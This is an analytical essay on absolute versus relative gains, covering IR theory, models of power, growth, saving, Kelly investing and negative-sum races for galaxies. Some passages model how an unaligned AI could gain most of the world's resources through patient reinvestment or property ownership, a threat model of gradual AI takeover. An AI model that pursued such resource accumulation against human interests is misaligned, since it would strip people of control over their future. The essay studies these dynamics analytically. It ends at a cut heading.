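International relations scholars have argued since the 1980s over whether states pursue *absolute gains*, improvements in what they themselves have, or *relative gains*, improvements compared with their rivals. Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, defended the second view, which realists hold. The opposing school, neoliberal institutionalism, accepted that cooperation is difficult without a world government, but held that international institutions could help states achieve it. Grieco replied that this school had misunderstood how the lack of a world government makes states less willing to cooperate. Realists think each state worries that a partner will gain more than it does and later use the advantage against it.

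The prisoner's dilemma shows how much the choice of measure matters. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a political scientist's blog post, uses a version in which two players each lose 1 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other loses 10. In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Over three rounds, however, the players lose 3 each if both always cooperate and 15 each if both always defect, so they have good reason to look for a way to cooperate.

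Now suppose each player cares only about the difference between its own result and the other's. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both give a difference of zero, so the players no longer have anything to gain by cooperating, however many rounds they play.

In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Robert Powell (1991) objected that the debate had traced the disagreement to different assumptions about what states want. Economists, by contrast, assume that a firm maximises profit under both perfect competition and monopoly, and explain its different behaviour by its different circumstances. In Powell's model, states likewise always care about their own absolute gains, but the constraints on them change. When the losses from fighting are low enough for force to be worth using, a state has to worry about a partner's larger gain, because the partner could turn it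 into a military advantage. When those losses are too high, that worry disappears and cooperation becomes feasible again.

A small example shows the mechanism, using invented numbers instead of Powell's. States A and B hold 100 units each. A trade deal would leave A with 160 and B with 120. After that, either state may attack. A war destroys some units, and the winner takes everything left. The chance of winning follows the ratio form with *m* = 2, so after the deal A would have a 64% chance of winning a war. Each state wants as many units as possible, regardless of how many the other has.

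| Units a war destroys | A's amount if it keeps the peace | A's expected amount if it attacks | What B can expect from the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 160 | 154 | 120 |
| 20 | 160 | 166 | 94 |

Without the deal, the states are evenly matched, neither gains by attacking, and B keeps its 100 units. B therefore accepts the deal when war would bring heavy losses and refuses it when the losses would be light. B's preferences are the same in both rows, although an observer would say that B had started to care about relative gains.

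The result also depends on A being unable to commit to peace. If A could, B would accept the deal in both cases. The terms matter too. When war destroys 20 units, A is tempted to attack only if it gets more than about 52 of the 80 units the deal creates. The possibility of a war that destroys this little therefore limits how lopsided a deal can be, but some deals still benefit both sides. Game Theory 101's *The Relative Gains Problem* has a similar conclusion for trade. A state can spend the proceeds on schools and parks or on weapons, so a partner facing extremely unfavourable terms may prefer not to trade at all.

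The side with more resources must also have a chance of winning that exceeds its share of them. If *m* were 1, A's chance of winning would equal its share, so its expected amount after a war would be the 160 units it already has, minus its portion of the destruction. A would never attack, however little war destroyed, and B could safely ignore A's larger gain.

According to the 2024 post, Powell took the argument further in a 1994 article, saying that both schools had mistaken an effect for a cause. How much a state cares about relative gains depends on how secure it is, so a theory should explain that concern. By the same reasoning, a party that ultimately wants an amount should guard its share to the extent that others could profitably attack it.

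Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less among many. Suppose a deal gives A 15 units and B 10. If they are the only two states and start with 100 each, B's share drops from 50% to 48.9%. If there are ten such states, the same deal raises B's share from 10% to 10.7%, because A and B both gain on the other eight. If B refuses and A makes the deal with another state, B's share drops to 9.8%. A state that cared only about its share would therefore reject the deal in the two-state case and accept it in the ten-state case.

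James Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, disputes this, arguing that the existing analysis of larger numbers depends on two inaccurate and unstated assumptions. The arithmetic above assumes that all nine other states matter equally to B, which is questionable. If only A could invade, the comparison that matters to B is still 115 against 110, and pulling ahead of eight distant states doesn't help.

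The 2024 post rejects the terms of the debate. It argues that anything worth fighting over can be divided like a dollar between two states, where one gets more only if the other gets less. It treats any benefits that follow from an agreement as a "dividend", separate from the division. In 1993, for example, China and India reaffirmed the status quo on their disputed border. The post counts this as a relative loss for India, despite any goodwill that followed, because India got less than it wanted. But the agreement left India's holdings unchanged, so India lost only relative to its claim. A party that cares about its final amount also has to count the dividend, since a slightly worse division can easily come with a much larger total.

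### Is power zero-sum?

Some realists accept all this about wealth but still insist on shares for power. In a passage that Read quotes, Robert Gilpin wrote that "one state's gain of power is by necessity another's loss", even if both are getting richer. This is a *zero-sum* view of power. On a *variable-sum* view, everyone can gain or lose power at once.

Read traces the realists' version to the extra assumption that a state's present power is its chance of winning a future war. On that assumption, one side in a two-sided war can gain power only if the other loses it, because their chances of winning add up to one. The assumption deserves to be taken seriously, as Read says, but it isn't part of the ordinary meaning of "power".

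Thomas Hobbes used the word "power" in both ways. In one book he described *power over* others, the excess of one person's power over another's, since equal powers that oppose each other cancel out. In *Leviathan* he described *power to* achieve things, which he defined as a person's present means of obtaining some future good. By the second definition, two people who learn to read both gain power, neither at the other's expense. In *Scarcity, Conflict, Desire* (1988), his Harvard dissertation, Read had already argued that everyone's power can in principle increase at the same time if power means the capacity to realise one's intentions, though scarcity, conflict and the things people happen to desire are obstacles in practice.

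The sociologist Talcott Parsons developed the most complete variable-sum theory, mainly in a 1963 essay. He was responding to C. Wright Mills, who argued that a small elite held more and more of the power in the United States. Parsons objected that Mills had considered only who gets power and had ignored how societies produce it. He modeled power on banking, where depositors trust a bank with their savings, the bank lends them out, and the investment can make the whole economy larger. Similarly, citizens accept new obligations to their government, which can then do things that nobody could do before. Parsons's main example was the New Deal, the expansion of the US government's economic role in the 1930s.

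The process can also reverse. Parsons compared the anti-communist accusations of the McCarthy era to a run on a bank, because collapsing trust destroyed power instead of moving it from one group to another. If a political system only repeats its routines, the quantity of power stays constant and one group can gain power only if another loses it. Zero-sum politics is thus a special case in Parsons's theory, much as a fixed total is a special case of *a = s × T*.

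Read admires Parsons's theory but finds a large gap in it. The theory explains how the power of the system grows but not who ends up with that power. Read compares this to an economist who can track national income but can't say anything about the median household. The historical sociologist Michael Mann used Parsons's ideas to explain the first states, around 3000 BC. In his account, those states created enormous collective power, but most of their inhabitants, who could no longer leave, were probably worse off. The total rose while most people's amounts probably fell. A party therefore can't tell from a growing total whether its own amount is growing.

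We can't always measure power to achieve things by amounts and power over others by shares. The political scientist David Baldwin, whose work Read discusses, shows that two parties' power over each other can increase at the same time, as when two countries come to depend on each other's trade. Read also objects to theories that consider only the power to achieve things, because one person's power over another often determines what the other can do. For example, a landlord who can evict a tenant at will affects far more than where the tenant lives.

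Read thinks that no one has yet produced an adequate variable-sum theory of power. He asks that such a theory trace gains and losses to individuals and groups, and that it allow power to grow even when some people do not gain any. Otherwise, a reform that took power from a dictator could never count as an increase in power.

The leads Read finds most promising are Baldwin's critique of realism and Mark Haugaard's account of democratic elections. Only one side can win a given election, so the contest for office is zero-sum. But the loser keeps the ability to compete again, whereas the loser of a violent struggle may be permanently powerless, so Haugaard concludes that the democratic system as a whole contains more power. The ability to compete again is close to flexible influence, since the loser can pursue different aims by the next election. Read adds that this depends on a real chance of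 winning. A group that loses every time keeps its votes and its share of the votes but has little power to do anything with them.

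## Models of growth: how shares move while everyone gets richer

A party that grows more slowly than the others can lose most of its share even if nobody takes anything from it.

If all parties grow at the same percentage rate, their shares stay fixed. A party that starts with eight times as much as another still has eight times as much a century later, when both may be far richer. If the rates differ, the ratio between two parties' amounts changes at the difference between the rates:

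*ratio after t years = starting ratio × exp((g − h) × t)*

Here *g* and *h* are the two parties' yearly growth rates, compounded continuously. Suppose one party holds 99% of all resources and grows at 3% a year, while the other holds the remaining 1% and grows at 5%.

| Years | Slower party's share | Slower party's amount, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1 |
| 100 | 93% | 20 times |
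| 230 | 50% | almost 1,000 times |
| 300 | 20% | 8,100 times |
| 460 | 1% | almost 1 million times |

The two parties have equal amounts after about 230 years, by which time the slower-growing party's amount has risen nearly a thousandfold. After another 230 years, each has the share the other started with.

The shares depend only on the two-point difference between the growth rates. At 1% and 3%, the slower party would also fall to half the total after 230 years, but it would have only ten times its original amount. At −1% and 1%, it would again fall to half, but with a tenth of its original amount. So a party can't tell from its falling share whether it is getting richer or poorer.

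### Saving

Growth rates differ partly because some parties reinvest more of what they earn. Christiano considers a case in which an unaligned AI invests everything for the long term and humans invest a tenth. If humans start with 99 units and the AI with 1, humans invest 9.9 units and the AI invests 1, so the AI's share rises from 1% to 1/10.9, or about 9%, in the long term.

This treats the difference as a single event, after which both sides reinvest at the same rate. A lasting difference has a much larger effect. If wealth earns 5% a year, and the AI reinvests all its earnings while humans reinvest a tenth of theirs, the AI's wealth grows at 5% a year and the humans' at 0.5%. The two are equally wealthy after about 102 years, by which time the humans are only about two-thirds richer than when they started. After 200 years the humans' share of the total is about 1%.

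When Wei Dai objected that even a one-time loss could be serious, Christiano agreed that people might neglect the long-term future. He was particularly worried that they would give resources to an unaligned AI that seemed like a good idea at the time, rather than just drop out of the competition. Giving resources to the AI does indeed reduce the humans' share more than spending them. If the humans spend 10 of their 99 units on themselves, they hold 98.9% of what is left, but if they give those 10 units to the AI, they hold 89%.

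### Why automation could stop inequality from correcting itself

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to keep growing unless redistribution or a shock such as a war interrupts it, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel say they think he was wrong about the past but probably right about the future. They start from the fact that capital has so far needed workers. A third hammer is less useful than the first two to someone with two hands. As the rich accumulate capital, each unit therefore earns less, and each hour of work becomes more valuable.

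Suppose 100 units of capital earn 10% a year, for an income of 10. If the owners double their capital and the return drops to 4%, their income drops to 8 and workers gain. The falling return then limits how much the rich can gain by accumulating capital. But if robots can do all the work, including building more robots, the return might stay at 10%, and doubling the capital would double the owners' income to 20.

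There is fairly strong evidence that capital and labour have complemented each other. Capital's share of national income in developed countries has mostly stayed between 20% and 40%, and a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that, at least in the United States, capital doesn't easily replace labour. But the argument assumes that machines will be able to replace workers throughout the supply chain, and this evidence doesn't show what will happen then.

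Even in that world, inequality would eventually settle if four conditions held:

- everyone faced the same tax rate;
- nobody's wealth suffered a shock;
- everyone saved the same fraction of income;
- everyone earned the same return.

Everyone's wealth would then grow at the same rate, so shares would stay fixed, but they would be very unequal. Trammell and Patel suggest an income Gini coefficient such as 0.95, on a scale from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 1 (one person has all of it). The highest on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

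Trammell and Patel expect the last two conditions to fail. If some people persistently save more than others for any reason, they will eventually be among the richest, and their lead will keep growing. The argument therefore doesn't depend on the rich saving more than the poor, though historically they have. Returns also differ, because some investments have fixed costs or are open only to large private investors. In the US, private firms' share of corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% recently. AI might make it easier for small savers to pool their money and get the same returns, but Trammell and Patel doubt that the gap will vanish.

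The same reasoning applies to countries. Poor countries have been able to catch up by importing equipment and know-how that make their workers more productive. If production no longer needs workers, this route disappears, and incomes per person stay roughly in proportion to the capital each country started with. Oil or minerals would help some countries, but natural resources bring in only about 5% of world income.

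All of this concerns shares. Trammell and Patel add in a later note that wages in a fully automated economy may even be very high in absolute terms. They address their investment advice to readers who care about their place in the distribution rather than their "absolute future budget".

### Replies to Trammell and Patel

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that capital's share of income may rise a lot, but thinks reaching 100% requires much stronger assumptions. He describes two ways labour's share could fall to zero. Machines could be perfect substitutes for people, leaving no task in which humans have a comparative advantage. Otherwise, capital would have to grow without limit, so that its income dwarfs wages that are still positive.

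Unlimited growth requires the return on new capital to stay above a minimum forever. Savers want some reward for waiting, perhaps 3% a year, and they also have to replace machines that wear out or go out of date. Fast progress raises the replacement cost, because next year's chip makes this year's less valuable. If depreciation is 30%, the minimum return is 33%. If the return ever falls below that, even at a capital stock far larger than today's, accumulation stops and capital's share might settle at 70% or 80%.

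That would protect the amount workers have, since they would still earn wages, but it may not keep shares of capital from diverging. In Albrecht's benchmark model, the return on capital after depreciation settles at exactly the rate savers require to delay consumption. A household slightly less patient than the rest would find that return too low and run its capital down, so differences in patience could still concentrate ownership.

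Albrecht also disputes the remedy. Trammell and Patel propose a global, progressive tax on capital, and they concede that it would slow growth in an economy where growth depends on saving. If the tax lowered the growth rate from 9% to 8%, the total after a century would be smaller by a factor of about 2.7. Someone would still come out ahead if the tax raised their share fivefold, but not if it only doubled their share. Albrecht expects workers to bear the burden during the transition, because savers who dislike the after-tax return will spend more and save less, leaving workers with less capital and lower wages. International coordination wouldn't prevent this, because the missing capital would never have been built in any country.

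Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, raised a different doubt in a June 2026 interview, Patel's *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do whatever people can.) He thinks few people want unlimited wealth. Once they have enough of what machines make, the return to accumulating more falls and the rich spend more. Trammell answered that a few people seem not to tire of capital, and that if they save more than everyone else, they will eventually hold most of it. Imas conceded that a few exceptions might be enough if wealth became that concentrated. Trammell thinks such people don't already hold most capital because their heirs squandered the fortunes or foundations spent them.

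Trammell also gave an example that shows why it matters which resource is counted. Suppose one robot can become 100 robots within a year, while the number of ballerinas stays the same. An investor whose robots multiply only fiftyfold has far more robots than before. But if everyone spends the same fraction of their robots' value on ballet, that investor can now buy only half as many performances. When one good grows and another doesn't, the amount of the fixed good people can buy depends on their share of the growing one, as with land at auction.

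In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises by basic maths, but he rejects the premises. Trammell and Patel assume that humans remain the main owners of capital, invest sensibly among much faster minds, and keep their property rights at any scale. Mowshowitz argues that if AIs are allowed to own property, those investing for the highest return will end up with nearly all of it, even if they respect what humans own. It is also hard to see how AIs could trade without being allowed to own property.

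This objection is the one most relevant to people who want to put off deciding what the future should contain. Nothing in the mathematics requires the patient investor to be a person, and an AI that never spends anything on food, housing or holidays is about as patient as an investor can be. Mowshowitz thinks a small tax could support everyone in great comfort if humans stayed in control, so the amount would be cheap to protect. It wouldn't stop the human share from shrinking. (Whether anyone should mind such inequality when nobody is poor is a moral question.)

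### What keeping a share costs in consumption

Lawrence Blume and David Easley coined the phrase *market selection hypothesis* for the idea that markets shift resources towards people who make better decisions. Economists had used the idea informally for decades. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that firms which happen to maximise their returns prosper and expand, while the others shrink, so economists may treat all firms as if they maximised. In their survey *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, Blume and Easley (2008) leave out learning and imitation to isolate the effect of wealth moving.

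In a simplified market, investors bet on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Each round, they divide their wealth between an asset that pays only on heads and another that pays only on tails. Investor A puts 60% on heads, matching the true odds, and B puts 50%. Both pay the same prices, so A's wealth relative to B's is multiplied by 1.2 on heads and by 0.8 on tails. Over ten rounds with six heads, that ratio rises by about 22%. If A starts with 1 unit and B with 99, A would typically catch up after about 230 rounds.

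*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) gives the general version. It measures how far an investor's portfolio is from the true odds by the *relative entropy*:

*I = Σ q × log(q ÷ α)*

For each possible outcome, *q* is its true probability and *α* is the fraction of wealth the investor puts on it. The sum is zero only when these fractions match the true probabilities exactly. If one investor has a lower sum than all the others, that investor's share tends to one and everyone else's tends to zero. The size of the economy doesn't affect this, as long as it stays between some floor and some ceiling. The prediction is only about shares, so the other investors may be getting richer or poorer as their shares shrink.

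If A spends 2% more of its wealth each round than B does, the extra spending almost exactly cancels A's advantage from better forecasts. To gain share, A has to limit its spending as well as forecast better.

A group with ordinary needs may have to cut its spending sharply to keep its share against a thrifty rival. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth that earns 10% a year. One reinvests 90% of its earnings and grows at 9%, and the other reinvests 60% and grows at 6%. After a century the second group's share has fallen from 50% to about 5%, although it is about 400 times as rich as it was. To keep its share, it would have had to reinvest 90% too, cutting its initial spending from 4% of its wealth a year to 1%. It would then have spent less for the first 46 years than it would have at the lower rate of saving, and more after that. The wait matters much more to people who need the money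 now than to people concerned with what happens to galaxies.

Blume and Easley also report a result by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner (1999) in which survival and success differ even more sharply. Firms that maximise the expected discounted value of their dividends will almost certainly fail eventually, while firms that follow other rules have a chance of surviving indefinitely. After enough time, practically all the surviving firms may be ones that never maximised profits. The failed firms had done what their owners wanted, but an observer who counted only shares would consider them unsuccessful.

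### What keeping a share costs in risk

Returns also depend on how much risk an investor takes. The *Kelly rule*, named after John Kelly, is to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, which gives the highest long-run growth rate. Suppose a risky asset either doubles or halves each round with equal odds, and cash keeps its value. An investor who puts everything into the asset gains nothing after one win and one loss. Putting in half each round, which is the Kelly fraction here, multiplies wealth by 1.5 after a win and 0.75 after a loss, for a gain of 12.5% over the two rounds.

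Trammell and Patel use this rule to predict who will own most of the world's wealth in the future. If everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, the share held by those who invest in a Kelly-like way will, with a probability that tends to one, exceed any given fraction below 100%. *Dreamtime Finance*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, gives a version of the rule that anyone could follow. An investor who expects land to be 30% of world wealth in the distant future puts 30% of their investments into land today, whatever its price.

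Over a shorter period, the best plan for maximising a share can differ from the best plan for maximising an amount. Lo, Orr and Zhang (2018), in *The growth of relative wealth and the Kelly criterion*, study an investor who wants to maximise its expected share of the total wealth held by itself and one rival. If the rival follows the Kelly rule, the investor should too, whatever its initial wealth. If the rival deviates slightly from the rule, the investor should deviate in the same direction if it is richer than the rival and in the opposite direction if it is poorer.

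The deviation can be large in the example of the asset that doubles or halves. Let the rival put everything into it. For a single round, the condition that Lo and colleagues derive gives these answers:

| Investor's starting share | Best fraction to put into the risky asset |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0% |
| 50% | 51% |
| 99% | 75% |

An investor with 99% has little share to gain from a win and some to lose if it sits out while its rival wins, so it partly copies the rival. At 75%, its typical growth drops from about 6% a round to 4.5%. If it copied the rival completely, it would hold exactly 99% after every round, but its amount would typically not grow.

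This result should trouble anyone who wants to preserve a share by copying a rival's strategy. Copying a reckless rival keeps the investor's share constant, but the investor would do far better by following the Kelly rule and letting the rival ruin itself. What copying offers is protection against the rival's luck. If the rival won ten times in a row, a chance of about one in a thousand, an investor who started with a 99% share and followed the Kelly rule would be down to about 85%.

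Trammell and Patel advise people who are far from the top to do the reverse and invest with unusually high risk, since "you will probably go bust, but it is your only hope of catching up". That advice suits someone who wants the best chance of reaching the top, but it is of little use to people trying to keep their options open, because it usually leaves them with nothing. Lo and colleagues show that someone who wants the highest expected share does best by following the Kelly rule when the rich are following it.

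### When growth itself speeds up

In the models so far, each party's growth rate doesn't depend on its size. Tom Davidson drops that assumption in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Today extra output can't quickly produce extra workers. Once AI and robots can do the work, a country can turn output into more labour, which produces more output. Davidson expects this loop to cause superexponential growth, though he notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

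His model makes a country's growth rate proportional to its output. Starting from *Y₀*, output after time *t* is

*Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)*

where *k* sets the speed. An economy that is twice as large therefore grows twice as fast to begin with, and the gap in growth rates then widens. Here is what happens to economies that start at 2 and 1.

| *k × t* | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Smaller economy's share |
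|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 33% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.33 | 25% |
| 0.40 | 10 | 1.67 | 14% |
| 0.49 | 100 | 1.96 | 2% |

By the last row, the smaller economy has nearly doubled while its share has fallen from 33% to 2%. The larger economy's output becomes infinite at time 0.5, when the smaller one's would be only 2, so the formula must stop applying before then. In the earlier example of steady growth, losing nearly all of a 99% share took centuries, during which the loser became almost a million times richer. Here the loser gets little growth to make up for its lost share.

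Trade is the first obstacle Davidson considers. If countries trade freely, they grow as a bloc, so a country can't outgrow a bloc made up of everyone else unless it has more than half of world output. The United States has about 25% now. Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson suggests that a similar rise could take the US to about 70%. The US and its allies together already have more than half.

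But no country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be painful. Advanced chips alone depend on factories and machines in many countries. Davidson thinks the leading country might still accept the loss. If ending trade divided everyone's output by three, a country with more than half the total would still have more than half. With output doubling every year or faster, it would soon recover what it lost. It could also separate gradually, or use the threat of ending trade to negotiate terms that kept it ahead.

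He finds the spread of technology a more serious objection. Followers can copy what leaders had to invent, and the leader's own companies will want to sell to them. For example, American AI systems might show German workers how to build robots in existing German factories, and those robots would then build more robots there. The leader could ban such sales, which would lower its own output but raise its share of future world output because its rivals would learn less.

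In an invented example of that choice, the leader has 60 units of output and the rest of the world has 40. If the leader allows the sales, everyone's output triples, and it has 180 units out of 300. If it blocks them, it has 150 and the rest of the world has 50. Blocking raises the leader's share from 60% to 75%, but leaves it with 30 fewer units than allowing the sales would. The rest of the world has 70 fewer, so total output is a third lower. A leader that wanted the largest amount would allow the sales, unless it expected something much more valuable to be divided later in proportion to output.

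Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He doubts that the US would do this to other democracies, because it would make Americans poorer too and conflict with many Americans' values. He thinks it more likely that the US and its allies would try to outgrow authoritarian states by extending their existing controls on chip exports, or that a small group would seize power and pursue dominance for its own sake.

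Parties might also hesitate to form a winning bloc because some of them could be left behind next. If 51 of 100 equal parties can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a single country has a government to stop part of it from breaking away.

His diffusion objection is compatible with Trammell and Patel's claim that catch-up growth will end. Poor countries used to catch up by applying imported technology to plentiful labour. Automation removes the value of that labour, but they could still copy the technology. A follower that copies everything might then grow at the leader's rate, which would keep its share from falling but not restore what it has lost.

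### Whether the long-run total is fixed

The growth in these models cannot continue for very long. If humanity's energy use grew at 3% a year, it would equal the Sun's output in a little over 1,000 years. Growth on Earth is a brief stage compared with the billions of years that stars will shine, so the final total depends mostly on how many resources there are to collect in space.

Christiano has argued that this total is nearly fixed, because almost all the resources available in the long run are at distant stars. Doubling the world economy this century doesn't increase those resources, but it may let people reach them sooner. The question is then how much an earlier start is worth.

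Delay loses a great deal in absolute terms. In *Astronomical Waste*, Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated that every second of delay in settling our supercluster of galaxies loses about 100 trillion potential human lives, even if people remain biological. Yet he concluded that cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Ord's figures also give speed a low priority. At his rate of one part in 5 billion a year, a century's delay loses one part in 50 million of what a civilisation could reach. If a party could raise its final share from 50% to 51% by having everyone wait a century, the larger share would increase its resources by 2%, while the delay would reduce them by 0.000002%.

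Ord is describing the loss from "having everyone wait", which comes from cosmic expansion alone. Because the total is fixed, a joint delay loses little. But waiting alone may be ruinous, since rivals may take the galaxies in the meantime, and whatever they take is no longer available to the party that waited.

It also makes the outcome depend heavily on when the division happens. In the example of growth at 3% and 5%, if the two parties divide the stars in proportion to their wealth after 100 years, the slower-growing party gets 93% of them. After 230 years it gets half, and after 460 years 1%. Its wealth rises throughout, but for a party that cares only about the long run, the extra wealth does not make up for the lost stars.

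Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever collected the rest would dominate the solar system's economy. Countries needn't divide that energy in proportion to their output. Davidson doesn't settle whether a country with 60% of world output could take only 60% of the energy or more than 90%. Even a proportional division could make a temporary lead permanent. If nobody divided up the energy, a country that had pulled ahead through better technology would eventually reach the limits of what technology can do, and the others would catch up. If it claimed the solar system while it was ahead, the others would have no unclaimed resources left to help them catch up.

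Christiano's argument works best for peaceful growth, which changes little except the arrival date. A race that burned up resources or ended in a catastrophe could lower the final total by far more than any delay would. The argument also applies only to people whose goals depend on distant stars. People who want only a comfortable life on Earth gain far more from the thousandfold growth that comes first.

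## Models of waste and threats: keeping a share of a shrinking total

Growth can shift shares while everyone gets richer, but some kinds of competition shrink the total without changing anyone's share.

In a talk in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished two problems that he thinks people too often confuse when they worry about how competition will affect the long-run future. One is *negative-sum competition*, which leaves the parties with less in total than an available alternative. Carlsmith also requires the alternative to be better for every participant. Arms races are the usual example. Two states build huge arsenals because each fears the other's, though both would rather keep small ones and spend the savings elsewhere. If they spend equally, neither gains any share of military power, and both are poorer.

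A party can also lose share because it is unable or unwilling to do what its rivals do. Carlsmith's main example is a set of values he calls "locust-like", which favour nothing except expanding and consuming resources as fast as possible. An agent with these values would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, but an AI that wants paperclips wouldn't, because it still needs some steel left at the end. A group may also fall behind because it refuses to lie and cheat, has fragile human bodies to protect, or stops to ask whether its plans cause suffering.

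The remedies also differ. Both states in an arms race gain if they agree to stop, so the difficulty is getting them to keep the agreement. Locusts gain nothing from slowing down, so no deal will appeal to them. The classic answer is to stop such values from arising or becoming powerful, which requires a degree of central control that Carlsmith also finds frightening.

He admitted in the discussion afterwards that the locusts are a slightly unfair example, since he can choose a rival from all possible values to suit his argument. It would be surprising if no conceivable values had an advantage over one's own. How worrying this is depends on which rivals actually appear.

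### A race for a second galaxy

On 7 April 2026, Wei Dai returned to Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption in an online thread. Dai objected that the assumption relies on a fixed total, which the world, and technological races in particular, plainly don't have. In the argument that followed, Dai offered a small model of negative-sum competition.

Two players each own half of a galaxy. They compete for a second galaxy by using up some of what they own, and each wins a portion of it equal to its share of the total effort. (This is the simplest of the contest functions described earlier.) If one player spends *c* and the other spends *d*, the first ends up with

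*U = (0.5 − c) + c ÷ (c + d)*

The first term is what the player has left of the old galaxy, and the second is what it wins of the new one. Extra spending reduces the first term one for one and increases the second at a rate of *d ÷ (c + d)²*, so the player should keep spending until this rate drops to one. Both players face the same problem, so they spend the same amount, and setting *c = d* gives *1 ÷ 4c = 1*, or *c* = 0.25.

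Each player burns half of what it had, keeps 0.25, wins half of the second galaxy and ends up with 0.75. If they had split the second galaxy without racing, each would have had 1. The race destroys a quarter of the total and leaves both shares at 50%.

Neither player can gain by cutting its spending alone. A player that cut its spending to 0.1 while the other still spent 0.25 would finish with about 0.69, and one that spent nothing would finish with 0.5.

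### When copying keeps the share and loses the resources

Dai's players are equal, so the model doesn't show what happens to a majority. Suppose instead that one side owns 0.9 of the first galaxy and the other owns 0.1, and that the smaller side spends everything it has. The larger side can choose how much to spend.

| Large side spends | Large side's final amount | Small side's final amount | Total | Large side's share |
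|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.90 | 47% |
| 0.216 | 1.37 | 0.32 | 1.68 | 81% |
| 0.5 | 1.23 | 0.17 | 1.40 | 88% |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 90% |

The figures are rounded. The last row is the copying strategy, in which the large side also spends everything, so the whole of the first galaxy is used up. The large side keeps exactly the 90% share it started with, and any other level of spending would give it a smaller share. It gets the most resources by spending about 0.216, which leaves it with half as much again as copying does but reduces its share to 81%. The large side would therefore spend quite different amounts depending on whether it wanted to preserve its share or its resources.

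Gaining the last few points of share destroys a particularly large amount per point. Going from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the share by about two points but destroys more than a quarter of what the large side would otherwise have had.

The second row would also result if both sides simply wanted as many resources as possible. The small side would like to spend more than the 0.1 it owns against a rival that spends 0.216. If the rival spent 0.9, the small side would cut its own spending to about 0.05 and keep the rest, and only something like Carlsmith's locusts would still spend everything.

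The two sides could also agree not to race. Dividing the second galaxy in proportion to current holdings would leave the large side with 1.8 and the small side with 0.2. But the small side can get 0.32 by racing, so it has no reason to accept less than about 22% of the second galaxy. At 22%, the large side would finish with about 1.68, a share of 84%. If the small side held out for 40%, the large side would finish with 1.5, a share of 75%. That is more resources than it would get from the race, but a smaller share. If the large side had resolved to keep its 90% share, it would have to reject every deal that the small side would accept.

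Whether the measures disagree depends on the size of the prize. If the prize is ten galaxies instead of one, spending everything becomes the large side's best plan by either measure. It finishes with 9 galaxies, compared with about 7.5 if it spends 0.216. The small side would then also prefer a proportional split, which would give it 1.1 galaxies instead of 1. So copying wastes most, relative to what it achieves, when the parties burn about as much as they are fighting over.

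### How a threat moves a share without destroying anything

Dai had opened the thread with another game, in which one side gains everything without anyone burning anything. Two players, A and B, want to win, and at most one can.

| Outcome | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

A would like to win but thinks B's victory is a decent second best. B considers A's victory no better than the destruction of everything.

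A moves first and has a button. Pressing it ends the game, with a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both players lose. A can also surrender, which gives B the win, or pass the button to B. B then has the same three options, with a 60% chance of winning if it presses. If both players pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

If A passes, B will press, because pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B, while passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and surrendering is worth nothing. A can work this out in advance, so it expects 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from passing. Pressing gives A an expected 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, and surrendering gives it a certain 2, so A surrenders at once.

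B wins everything without anyone pressing the button. B doesn't have to state a threat, because A can see that pressing would be in B's interest. A can't use the same strategy, even though it has the same button and the chance to press it first, because it would rather surrender than gamble.

A loses everything only because it is more tolerant than B. If each player valued the other's victory at 2, passing would be worth 2.5 to each, so both would pass and have equal chances, with no risk of destruction. If each considered the other's victory worthless, A would press immediately, because it would get nothing once B had the button.

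A surrenders, though, only if it values B's victory at more than 1.8, which is 60% of the value it places on its own. Someone who thinks a future full of paperclips is about as bad as an empty one would press the button instead. This kind of threat works best against people who see a lot of good in a rival's future, or who think destruction is much worse than defeat.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had suggested in the thread that the parties would probably negotiate their way out of wasteful races easily, because he doesn't expect many of them to have locust-like values. Dai answered that the strategy-stealing assumption fails even if negotiation is easy. The outcome of the button game is already efficient, meaning that no other outcome would be better for one player without being worse for the other, yet the cautious player ends up with nothing. A deal can therefore protect the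 total without preserving a party's share, as the small side's demand for 22% of the second galaxy also illustrates.

The share is also a poor guide to action for someone in A's position. Pressing the button gives A a 60% chance of a 100% share. Otherwise nobody has anything, so A's share is undefined. To compare pressing with surrendering, A has to decide how bad it would be to lose everything, which the share doesn't measure.

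### Which failures need a total that can change

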